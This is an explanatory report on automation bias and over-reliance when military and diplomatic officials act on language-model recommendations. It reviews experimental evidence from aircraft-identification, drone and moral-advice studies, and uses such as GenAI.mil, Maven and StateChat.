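# Automation bias and over-reliance when officials act on language model recommendations in military and diplomatic decisions

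## What is automation bias, and where do officials use language models?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants and to check it too little. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying airline pilots. It now also matters in war and diplomacy, because soldiers, intelligence analysts and diplomats have begun to use large language models. These AI systems are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

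Officials mostly use language models within decision-support systems, software that supplies information or recommendations which a person may accept or reject. Militaries often call this having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's proposal before it takes effect. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the phrase creates a false sense of security, because the person may defer to the machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn also notes that both the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and the draft text of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons refer to automation bias.

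### From the cockpit to the staff office

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996). By then, airliner computers flew much of the route, monitored the engines and alerted crews to problems. Mosier and Skitka argued that people use the computer's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

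The shortcut leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine. For example, a warning light signals an engine fire while the temperature gauges read normal, and the pilot shuts the engine down because of the light alone. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when the engine is overheating but the light stays dark and the pilot doesn't notice. The pilot could have caught both errors by checking the gauges. An intelligence analyst can make the same kinds of error by passing on a threat that a model invented or by overlooking a report that the model's summary left out.

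In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley discussed automation bias as part of a wider account of how people use machines. They called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse", and they attributed much disuse to frequent false alarms. The distinction still matters because correcting one problem can easily cause the other.

From here on, over-reliance means following machine advice when it is wrong, whatever the reason. Automation bias is one cause, but people may also follow bad advice that they doubt, such as a lieutenant with ninety seconds to answer or a clerk ordered to enter whatever the system proposes. Counting mistakes doesn't show why people made them, and different causes need different remedies. Training might help someone who trusts the system too much, but it would not help someone who has no time.

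The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgment. It can be just as dangerous. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the climb angle better than they can, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), an officer who has done staff work in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community, lists both surrender to automation bias under stress and distrust of valid machine outputs as risks for a headquarters staff.

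The ideal is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence allows. So an officer who follows a well-supported recommendation that later proves false has not necessarily been careless.

### Two rates

Every piece of advice is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

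| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Good advice used | Good advice lost |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, a commission error | Error caught |

Two rates come out of the table, one from each row:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

An invented example shows why both rates are necessary. An analyst receives 200 machine judgments on whether a vehicle in a photograph is a missile launcher. The machine is right 160 times and wrong 40 times. The analyst follows 144 of the right judgments and rejects 16, then follows 24 of the wrong ones and rejects 16. The over-reliance rate is 24 ÷ 40, or 60 per cent. The under-reliance rate is 16 ÷ 160, or 10 per cent. Since the question has only two answers, rejecting a wrong judgment gives the right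 answer, so the analyst is correct 144 + 16 = 160 times out of 200.

A colleague who accepts every recommendation without checking it is also correct 160 times out of 200, with an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent and an under-reliance rate of zero. A commander who saw only the final score could not tell the two apart, although the colleague catches no errors and the other catches four in ten.

The rates should also be reported with the raw counts. If engineers improve the machine until it is right 190 times out of 200, the colleague's over-reliance rate stays at 100 per cent, but the colleague acts on 10 wrong judgments instead of 40. The rate measures how well the person screens bad advice, but the harm also depends on how much bad advice there is and what follows from each mistake.

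This arithmetic is hard to apply to real staff work for two reasons. First, omission errors fit the table only if an observer counts the machine's silence as advice that nothing is there. Second, somebody has to know the right answer. A vehicle either is a launcher or is not, but nobody may ever learn whether a foreign minister should have sent a protest note. For such questions, researchers often use the switching rate instead, which is the share of trials in which a person changes an initial answer after seeing advice. It measures how often advice changes people's answers, but not whether the changes make those answers more accurate.

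### How a language model differs from an alarm

Automated military advice is older than language models. In the 1980s, the US military fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, whose rule-based software could engage incoming missiles and aircraft once operators switched that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). These systems have a narrow task, as do target classifiers, which sort images into categories. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates tight scope with a tool that works out from an image what a sniper at a given spot can see. Engineers can test such a tool on the task it will perform and publish how often it fails. An operator who works with it for months may also learn when it tends to err, such as by raising false alarms in heavy rain, and adjust.

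Users can ask a language model nearly any question. Probasco and colleagues describe early product demonstrations in which a single assistant, a kind of "battle buddy", identified enemy units, looked up facts about the countries at war, analysed intelligence, drafted plans and sent commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They accept the use of language models for decision support, but object when nobody has marked which tasks the developers tested, because operators will then use the system for untested tasks.

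A user cannot learn a single error rate for a language model, because its accuracy varies by task. A model that translates a communiqué almost perfectly may do badly at predicting how a rival government will respond to it, yet it presents both answers in the same interface and with the same confidence. Probasco and colleagues distinguish sharply between predictions based on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, and predictions about what people will do, for which good models and direct observations are lacking. Some uncertainty about human behavior would remain even with perfect data. An operator who has seen the model succeed at physical predictions has learned very little about how well it predicts what people will do.

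The model behind a chatbot can also change after officials have learned to use it. The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, ran on Anthropic's Claude until the president directed agencies to cancel Anthropic contracts. The department then switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and according to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, the chatbot's knowledge of events then ended in May 2024 instead of June 2025. A diplomat who still relied on the earlier model's cutoff would overestimate how current the chatbot was by thirteen months.

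A language model gives an argument along with its answer, and reading the argument can feel like having checked the answer. A warning light gives no reasons, so a pilot who doubts it has to look at the gauges. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has cautioned commanders that language models can present false information confidently, invent justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The conversational form may add to this risk, and Probasco and colleagues worry that it encourages operators to think of the software as something close to a human companion.

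Verification cost, the time, effort and access needed to check a recommendation independently, is also higher for language models. Checking the engine light takes a glance at another dial. Checking a two-page digest of several hundred documents may take an afternoon of reading them, and an officer without clearance for some of them cannot check it at all.

The same flexibility can also work against bias. Unlike an alarm, a language model can be asked for the case against its own conclusion or the analyst's. REASON, a US intelligence research programme that Probasco and colleagues include among the narrower projects, aims to help analysts improve their arguments by evaluating and challenging their conclusions.

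### What the Pentagon uses

How much harm a wrong output can do depends partly on the job officials give the model. They can use it to summarise material that somebody else will judge, to recommend an action, or to rank several targets or courses of action (the military term for complete plans offered to a commander as choices). These jobs overlap, since even a summary involves choosing what to leave out.

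American policy encourages all three. Desmarais writes in *AI on the battlefield* that the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 aims to secure American military dominance by removing barriers to AI and funding projects that keep the country ahead of rivals, as part of a drive to make the armed forces "AI-first". A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 also gave the Pentagon's chief AI office authority to open up data held by separate units. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider this separation of data the main obstacle to wider use of decision-support systems. The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to a notice that Newsroom America carried.

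Most American defence personnel will encounter language models through GenAI.mil, a website that gives access to commercial chatbots in versions cleared for sensitive but unclassified material. It has been open to service members, civilian staff and contractors since December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil at the end of August 2026. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, published by the Pentagon's own news service, that the additions were meant to give users a second and third opinion. Users can chat, upload files, have the model answer from those files and run longer research tasks, according to CDO Magazine (2026).

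The platform's confirmed uses are mainly summarising and drafting. The department describes ChatGPT Mil as support for "document-heavy" unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) covers officials' accounts of using the platform to write reports to Congress. But a planner can also ask it which of three plans is best, and so use it for advice without anyone having decided that it should have that role. In his launch message, which Lopez quotes, Hegseth told every employee to work with AI daily and added that "it should be your teammate". This does not require employees to trust the tool, but it does mean that many use it before they know where it fails.

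Use of generative AI in the Defense Department has grown quickly. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the department had roughly 80,000 users when the second Trump administration began and 1.7 million, out of 3 million personnel, in September 2026. He estimated that about half a million of them use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher official figure, which is hard to reconcile with Mazol's. Mazol also said that the newest models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks, where the questions will be more serious than how to format a memo.

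Logins are a weak measure of a language model's influence. Canter wrote in the same month that Pentagon staff officers still make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices, essentially as their predecessors did in 1956.

### Maven, and the dispute over Claude's part in it

The Maven Smart System is much more directly involved in the use of force. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google helped build in the 2010s to help analysts process large volumes of video. Google withdrew in 2018 after protests from its employees, and the software company Palantir took over. Maven now combines intelligence and other data into one picture for commanders. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), its three main functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco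 report that in 2022 a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

There is official evidence that Maven as a whole recommends and ranks. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that it was using a range of AI tools to manage data (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Mazol says that the number of Maven users doubled from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September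 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

None of this shows what the language model inside Maven does. Most of Maven is not a language model, and the parts that fuse data and assess damage predate the technology. Anthropic has said that Claude runs on classified government networks and does intelligence analysis for the department, but accounts of its part in particular operations come from press reports, which differ. The Decoder, relaying the Washington Post, said that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and ranked by importance. Defense One, drawing on the Economist's Shashank Joshi, said that Claude does not directly recommend targets and serves as a sophisticated interface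 that links Maven's other components for the operator. Giorgos Verdi, a policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations, likewise told Desmarais that Claude probably handled more mundane tasks, such as sorting satellite images, in Iran and in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president.

Both accounts can be true, since the Post describes the whole system and Defense One describes one component. The difference matters for automation bias. If Claude ranked the targets, officers were following a language model's judgment. If it only fetched and phrased other software's findings, the ranking came from elsewhere, but the model still shaped what officers read. American policy leaves the final selection of every target to a human, but that does not show how closely that person examines each one. The arrangement has probably changed since the spring. After Anthropic refused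 to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Hegseth announced a six-month phase-out of Claude, and the department signed an agreement with OpenAI for classified work.

### Foreign ministries and other countries

Language models suit diplomacy because much of the work is reading and writing. Belfer Center (2025) describes diplomats using AI every day to draft speeches and bilateral agreements, summarise documents, translate and prepare briefings. It also imagines a crisis in which an AI platform condenses days of interagency analysis in time for the secretary of state to approve a statement that helps free a Philippine ship. The platform in this scenario does the analysis behind the decision, which is much closer to recommending than everyday drafting and summarising are.

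StateChat, the US State Department's in-house chatbot, handles sensitive but unclassified information, according to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). Staff use it mainly for research and drafting. The department's posts and offices produced an average of 6,300 diplomatic cables a day in 2023. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, published by TMF, the government fund that paid for the project, says the tool has reached 62,000 employees and that users report saving about two hours a week. These figures don't measure how often users caught mistakes.

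At least one planned use went beyond drafting. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) describes a June 2025 cable stating that StateChat would help pick the foreign service officers who sit on the annual promotion panels. Picking panel members is similar to ranking them, and it can affect who gets promoted in the diplomatic service.

Outside the United States, the evidence mostly concerns decision-support systems in general. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with strategic and tactical systems. All of them sift intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting, so they produce recommendations or contribute to them. They are not necessarily language models, so findings about how Israeli officers treated Lavender's output would not automatically apply to a chatbot.

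Sources disagree about China. Verdi and Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Desmarais that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military in any way. That seems too strong, because Probasco and colleagues cite calls from the People's Liberation Army for software to model command decisions at battalion and company level, and a Chinese company that markets a combat intelligence system for commanders. But requesting and marketing such software are far from proof that Chinese officers act on a language model's advice. The same caution applies to France, where the defence company Thales offers commanders a tool called Anticipe that combines wargaming with machine learning.

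## How often do people follow wrong machine advice in military tasks?

In a recent experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about 8 per cent of the time, and civilians of a similar age did so about 18 per cent of the time. In another experiment, students and online volunteers gave up their own answer in most cases when a robot randomly disagreed with it. The results differ widely, partly because the researchers counted different things. The cadets could also work out the right answer from a picture, while the volunteers had only their memory. The researchers scripted the advice in all of these studies, so the rates may not hold for a language model.

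### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Respondents used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. They first completed five untimed practice rounds, with feedback after each answer. In the ten test rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

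After each answer, an adviser usually offered its own identification, and respondents could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its identification was right. In about one round in nine, respondents got no advice and their first answer stood.

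Respondents switched their answers in 23 per cent of the 80,158 rounds with advice. This figure understates how often they switched when the advice contradicted them. The task had only two possible answers and the advice was as likely to be wrong as right, so it contradicted them in only about half of the rounds. If hardly anyone switched when the advice agreed with them, respondents switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

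Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points, for both the algorithm and the analyst. People switched slightly more often for the human when the adviser was described as well tested, and slightly more often for the AI when it was described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even a half-trained algorithm better than a half-trained person.

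Respondents' own skill mattered more. Those who got every practice round wrong switched their answer in response to AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The switching was partly sensible, because much of it came from people who had little reason to prefer their own answer. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5.

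### The curve of AI knowledge

The best-known result concerns how people's prior knowledge of AI relates to their trust in it. Horowitz and Kahn expected novices to distrust AI, people with a little knowledge to trust it too much, and well-informed people to fall in between. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. To test their prediction, they measured knowledge on an index from 0 to 1 that combined a short quiz, general familiarity with AI and experience of using it.

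The predicted rate of switching on AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. With familiarity alone, the rate rose from 19 per cent to 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent. So people who had heard a fair amount about AI but didn't know it well were the most likely to switch.

The right-hand end of the curve is weaker than it looks. In the fitted model, the log-odds of switching change with the index score *x* by

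1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This expression peaks at *x* = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. It gives 20 per cent at a score of zero and does not fall to 16 per cent until a score of 1. The highest score in the summary data was 0.86, where it gives about 19 per cent. Three-quarters of respondents scored below roughly 0.31, and only 25 people out of some 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The data support a rise followed by a fall, but they give much less support to the idea that experts defer to AI less often than novices do.

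The curve also shows who changed their answers most often, not who made the most mistakes by doing so, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. That makes it an imperfect measure of automation bias. A further analysis, which comes closer to measuring judgment, looked at people who had done badly in practice and at AI advice that either corrected or spoiled their first answer. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches were corrections, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped these people judge when to follow the advice.

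### The repeat at West Point

A later experiment gives reason to expect soldiers to do the task differently from the general public. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect this, and had defended surveying the public on that ground. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

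Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to identify it correctly. They counted respondents as following wrong advice if they switched answers to match it. The table gives the results and a row of arithmetic that explains them.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Young civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong | 1,592 | 516 |
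| Switched to match wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all such rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of half of them, the approximate number with wrong advice | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Model-adjusted rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The right figures for how often people followed wrong advice are 18.2 and 8.3 per cent. They come from the statistical model, which used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are lower because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have made this mistake. Whether the advice was right was random, so about half the rounds had wrong advice. Counting only those rounds roughly doubles the percentages, which brings them close to the model's figures.

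The difference between the groups is unlikely to be chance, even though the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes. The model's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians. The true gap may be wider, because people could count as following wrong advice only if they started with the right answer, not if they started with the wrong answer and the AI agreed. Cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent, so cadets probably started with the right answer more often.

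However, both rates come from favourable conditions. A careful respondent could find the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide, which is about as easy as checking ever gets. Even so, when the AI was wrong, almost one in five of the young civilians' answers were also wrong.

### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion far more often than automation bias. Aversion occurred in 45.1 per cent of the rounds for civilians and 44.4 per cent for cadets. The counts behind these percentages do not support the paper's conclusion that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice made them no readier to accept good advice.

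The civilians' 45.1 per cent is 718 rounds, and the cadets' 44.4 per cent is 229. Only about half of all rounds had right advice, roughly 796 for civilians and 258 for cadets. If all 718 and 229 rounds were true rejections, both groups would have turned down right advice about nine times in ten. But in a task with two answers, people can reject right advice only if their first answer was wrong. The cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in nearly nine out of ten rounds with right advice, although they got more than three-quarters right in practice.

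The likely explanation is how the researchers coded the answers. They counted cadets as following the advice only if they switched their answer to match it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice, although most people would call that agreement.

Practice scores give a rough idea of how much this matters. If cadets did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, they were already right in about 199 of the 258 rounds with right advice. That leaves 59 in which the AI could have corrected them, and they refused in about 30, or half. The same calculation for civilians gives 304 refusals in 382 chances, or four in five. These estimates could be well off, since the test rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not. But they show that cadets could have been much more willing than civilians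 to accept correction, even though the two groups' overall percentages were nearly equal. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would show less aversion and counted the 44 to 45 per cent result as evidence against this, but the question remains open.

The paper acknowledges part of the problem, noting that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine. The same coding also undermines the comparison between the two kinds of error, because a round in which everyone agreed and was right would still add to the aversion total.

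### What explains the cadets' lower rate?

The experiment did not test chatbots or training. Defense One (2026) nevertheless reported it as reassuring news that cadets can learn to be more sceptical of AI's output, and compared it with Americans' willingness to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it.

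The cadets differed from the civilians in what they knew and believed about AI. They averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for civilians, and 14 per cent of them answered both quiz questions correctly. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

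In the statistical model, only membership of the West Point group predicted who followed wrong advice. The effects of AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores were too small to distinguish from zero. The model included only straight-line effects, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey. Still, its results don't directly support the idea that AI lessons made the difference. West Point also selects its students, who may have been more careful before they arrived.

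The comparison group has problems too. The civilians came from all nine countries, and 57 per cent were women, against 28 per cent of the cadets. The civilians answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. That is true, but whether people believe an AI adviser may well depend on whether they have used one. The cadets were 236 volunteers from the 529 the course director invited, and they earned a very small amount of course credit. They also have much less experience than the officers who would use these systems in a headquarters, although researchers have separately surveyed war college officers and security experts.

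Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the young civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was human or AI made no clear difference to the cadets. These rates are about half the overall switching rates that the paper gives elsewhere (14 per cent for cadets and 23 for civilians), and it does not explain why. The cadets appeared to give weight to testing, which is sensible, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other. An army that teaches officers to look for evidence of testing also has to make sure that the evidence is real.

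The experiment could not measure omission errors. Respondents gave only one answer in rounds without advice, so the researchers could not tell whether receiving no advice made anyone less watchful.

### When people have only their memory to go on

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone and had no way to check the machine's advice. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which one it had carried.

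After participants answered and rated their confidence, a robot agreed with them in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether they were right. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether their answers were correct. The robot introduced itself as fallible and told them that the final decision was theirs. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

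In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked in a laboratory with either a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 American adults did the task online.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
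| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The gap between these switching rates and the aircraft survey's 23 per cent is smaller than it seems, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. Over all trials, participants switched about 30 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 35 per cent online. Those rates are still higher than the aircraft survey's, as one would expect when participants had nothing to check the robot's advice against.

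Some reversals corrected errors, because the robot disagreed at random. The loss of accuracy is therefore a better measure of harm than the number of reversals. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the laboratory and 24 online, where participants who had taken the robot's views into account were less accurate than chance.

Participants also had some reason to defer. Their confidence in their own answers averaged only about 55 out of 100, and those who deferred had been less confident than those who did not. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. It is reasonable to listen to a partner you believe is better at a task, but participants were wrong to believe this when their only evidence was the robot's description of itself.

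People can follow a machine's advice without being convinced by it. In the laboratory, students who changed their answer to match the robot's were no more confident afterwards (48 out of 100) than before (49). A commander who saw only their final answers would see that they agreed with the robot, but could not tell that they were unsure.

The robot's human appearance mattered very little. Online, participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when the humanoid disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to software on a screen. But Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military threat-detection procedures, and none of their participants were trained operators.

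### Advice on a question with no right answer

Advice can sway cadets on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing every soldier to save every civilian would kill six million people, and sacrificing every civilian to save every soldier would kill four million.

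The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, and they chose again. Thirty of the 62 cadets moved towards the recommendation (20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person). When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

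This rate measures how often cadets changed their answers, not how often they were wrong, since nobody can say which division of deaths was correct. Every cadet received advice, so the experiment also cannot separate the adviser's influence from the effect of thinking about the question again. Cadets advised by a robot changed their answers just as often as those advised by a person, even though several of them said that a computer could not be trusted on morals. Hardly any said that they had simply done as the adviser asked. People's reported trust in a machine may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

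### How far the rates carry over to language models

One important difference between a language model and the advisers in these experiments is that a language model gives reasons for its answer. The aircraft adviser gave a one-line verdict, and even the talkative drone robot only repeated its answer.

The other difference is accuracy. The advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was no better than chance, and no army would knowingly field such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a systematic review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for military staffs, the 8 per cent figure could be too low for a tool that officers have seen succeed for months. Such a tool would give wrong advice less often, but officers might catch a smaller share of it.

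### Evidence from serving soldiers

*Black Box Warfare*, the study closest to real operations, reported strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice that is the opposite of over-reliance. Its researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were especially averse when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but features explaining the AI's advice reduced this aversion (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

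This study had far more participants than the West Point study, and they were serving personnel, so it seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. Their refusals were not necessarily wrong, since an officer who declines to strike a correctly identified target because families live next door may be making a legal or moral judgment that the software's recommendation did not include. Holbrook and colleagues saw a similar reluctance among their volunteers, who were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

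If explanations make people accept more advice of every kind, they will accept more bad advice too, so less aversion is not always an improvement. Researchers would need both the over-reliance and under-reliance rates to tell whether explanations improved judgment or only increased compliance.

Research outside the military offers a possible reason why soldiers and volunteers behave differently. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave advice more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. Experienced forecasters, however, relied on algorithms less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, suggests that some of the apparent aversion to algorithms is a preference for one's own judgment, which would make people resist a human adviser as well.

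The aircraft experiments fit that suggestion fairly well. People with better practice scores switched their answers less often, and cadets treated human and AI advisers much the same. Experience may therefore make officers less likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite the *USS Vincennes* as a case in which rejecting a machine's correct output led to deaths.

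## Why do people accept a language model's answer without checking it?

Checking takes time, and a good language model is usually right, so accepting its answers unchecked is often sensible. It becomes automation bias when people skip a worthwhile check because they overrate the model. They may overrate it because its prose is polished or because it agrees with what they already think. When researchers secretly made a chatbot give wrong answers to reasoning puzzles in a laboratory, people who consulted it accepted nearly three-quarters of those answers.

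### When a check is worth making

A simple rule helps to separate reasonable reliance from bias. Checking pays when

(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *r* is the model's reliability, the chance that its answer is right, and *d* is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one. *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the loss from doing the check, in the same units. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

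Suppose an intelligence analyst needs 10 minutes to check a model's summary against its sources. The check catches half of all errors, and acting on a wrong summary wastes 20 hours.

| | *r* = 0.98 | *r* = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss prevented | 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 12 minutes | 0.005 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 3 minutes |
| Cost of the check | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Is the check worth making? | Yes | No |

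Checking stops being worthwhile once the model's reliability rises above about 98.3 per cent. An analyst who skips the check at 99.5 per cent and passes on an error has over-relied on the model, but the decision not to check was reasonable. The better model without checks also lets through fewer errors than the less reliable model with checks, one wrong summary in 200 compared with one in 100.

A 10-minute check is worthwhile when the stakes are higher. If a wrong summary wasted 200 hours, the check would save 30 minutes on average, even if the model were right 99.5 per cent of the time. Nobody can convert the harm from a strike on the wrong building into minutes, but any plausible figure would justify a much longer check.

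*r* is the hardest number to know because a model's reliability varies from task to task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses a "blind" user who knows only the model's average reliability, as when an organisation tells its staff to use a model by default. An average of 98 per cent could mean 99.5 per cent on nine tasks in ten and 84.5 per cent on the tenth. With the analyst's other numbers, a check would prevent 3 minutes of loss on an easy task and 93 minutes on a hard one. An analyst who could tell the tasks apart would check only the hard ones, but one who had seen the model succeed on a run of easy tasks might check none. The military has this problem too. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that an Anthropic official worried most that the company had never validated its model for compiling lists of targets.

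### Trust in an aid that is usually right

According to research summarised in *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), people watch an automated aid less closely once it has proved reliable, and they check more after experiencing its failures than after only hearing about them. Much of this is sensible, since a good record is evidence that *r* is high. But people who stop checking also stop collecting evidence, so they may not notice when the model changes or the questions get harder. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that as errors become rarer, checks do less to catch them and more to keep users' trust accurate. The rule above leaves out the benefit to trust, so it undervalues an occasional check.

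People may, however, trust a chatbot before it has a good record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how much participants still relied on it.

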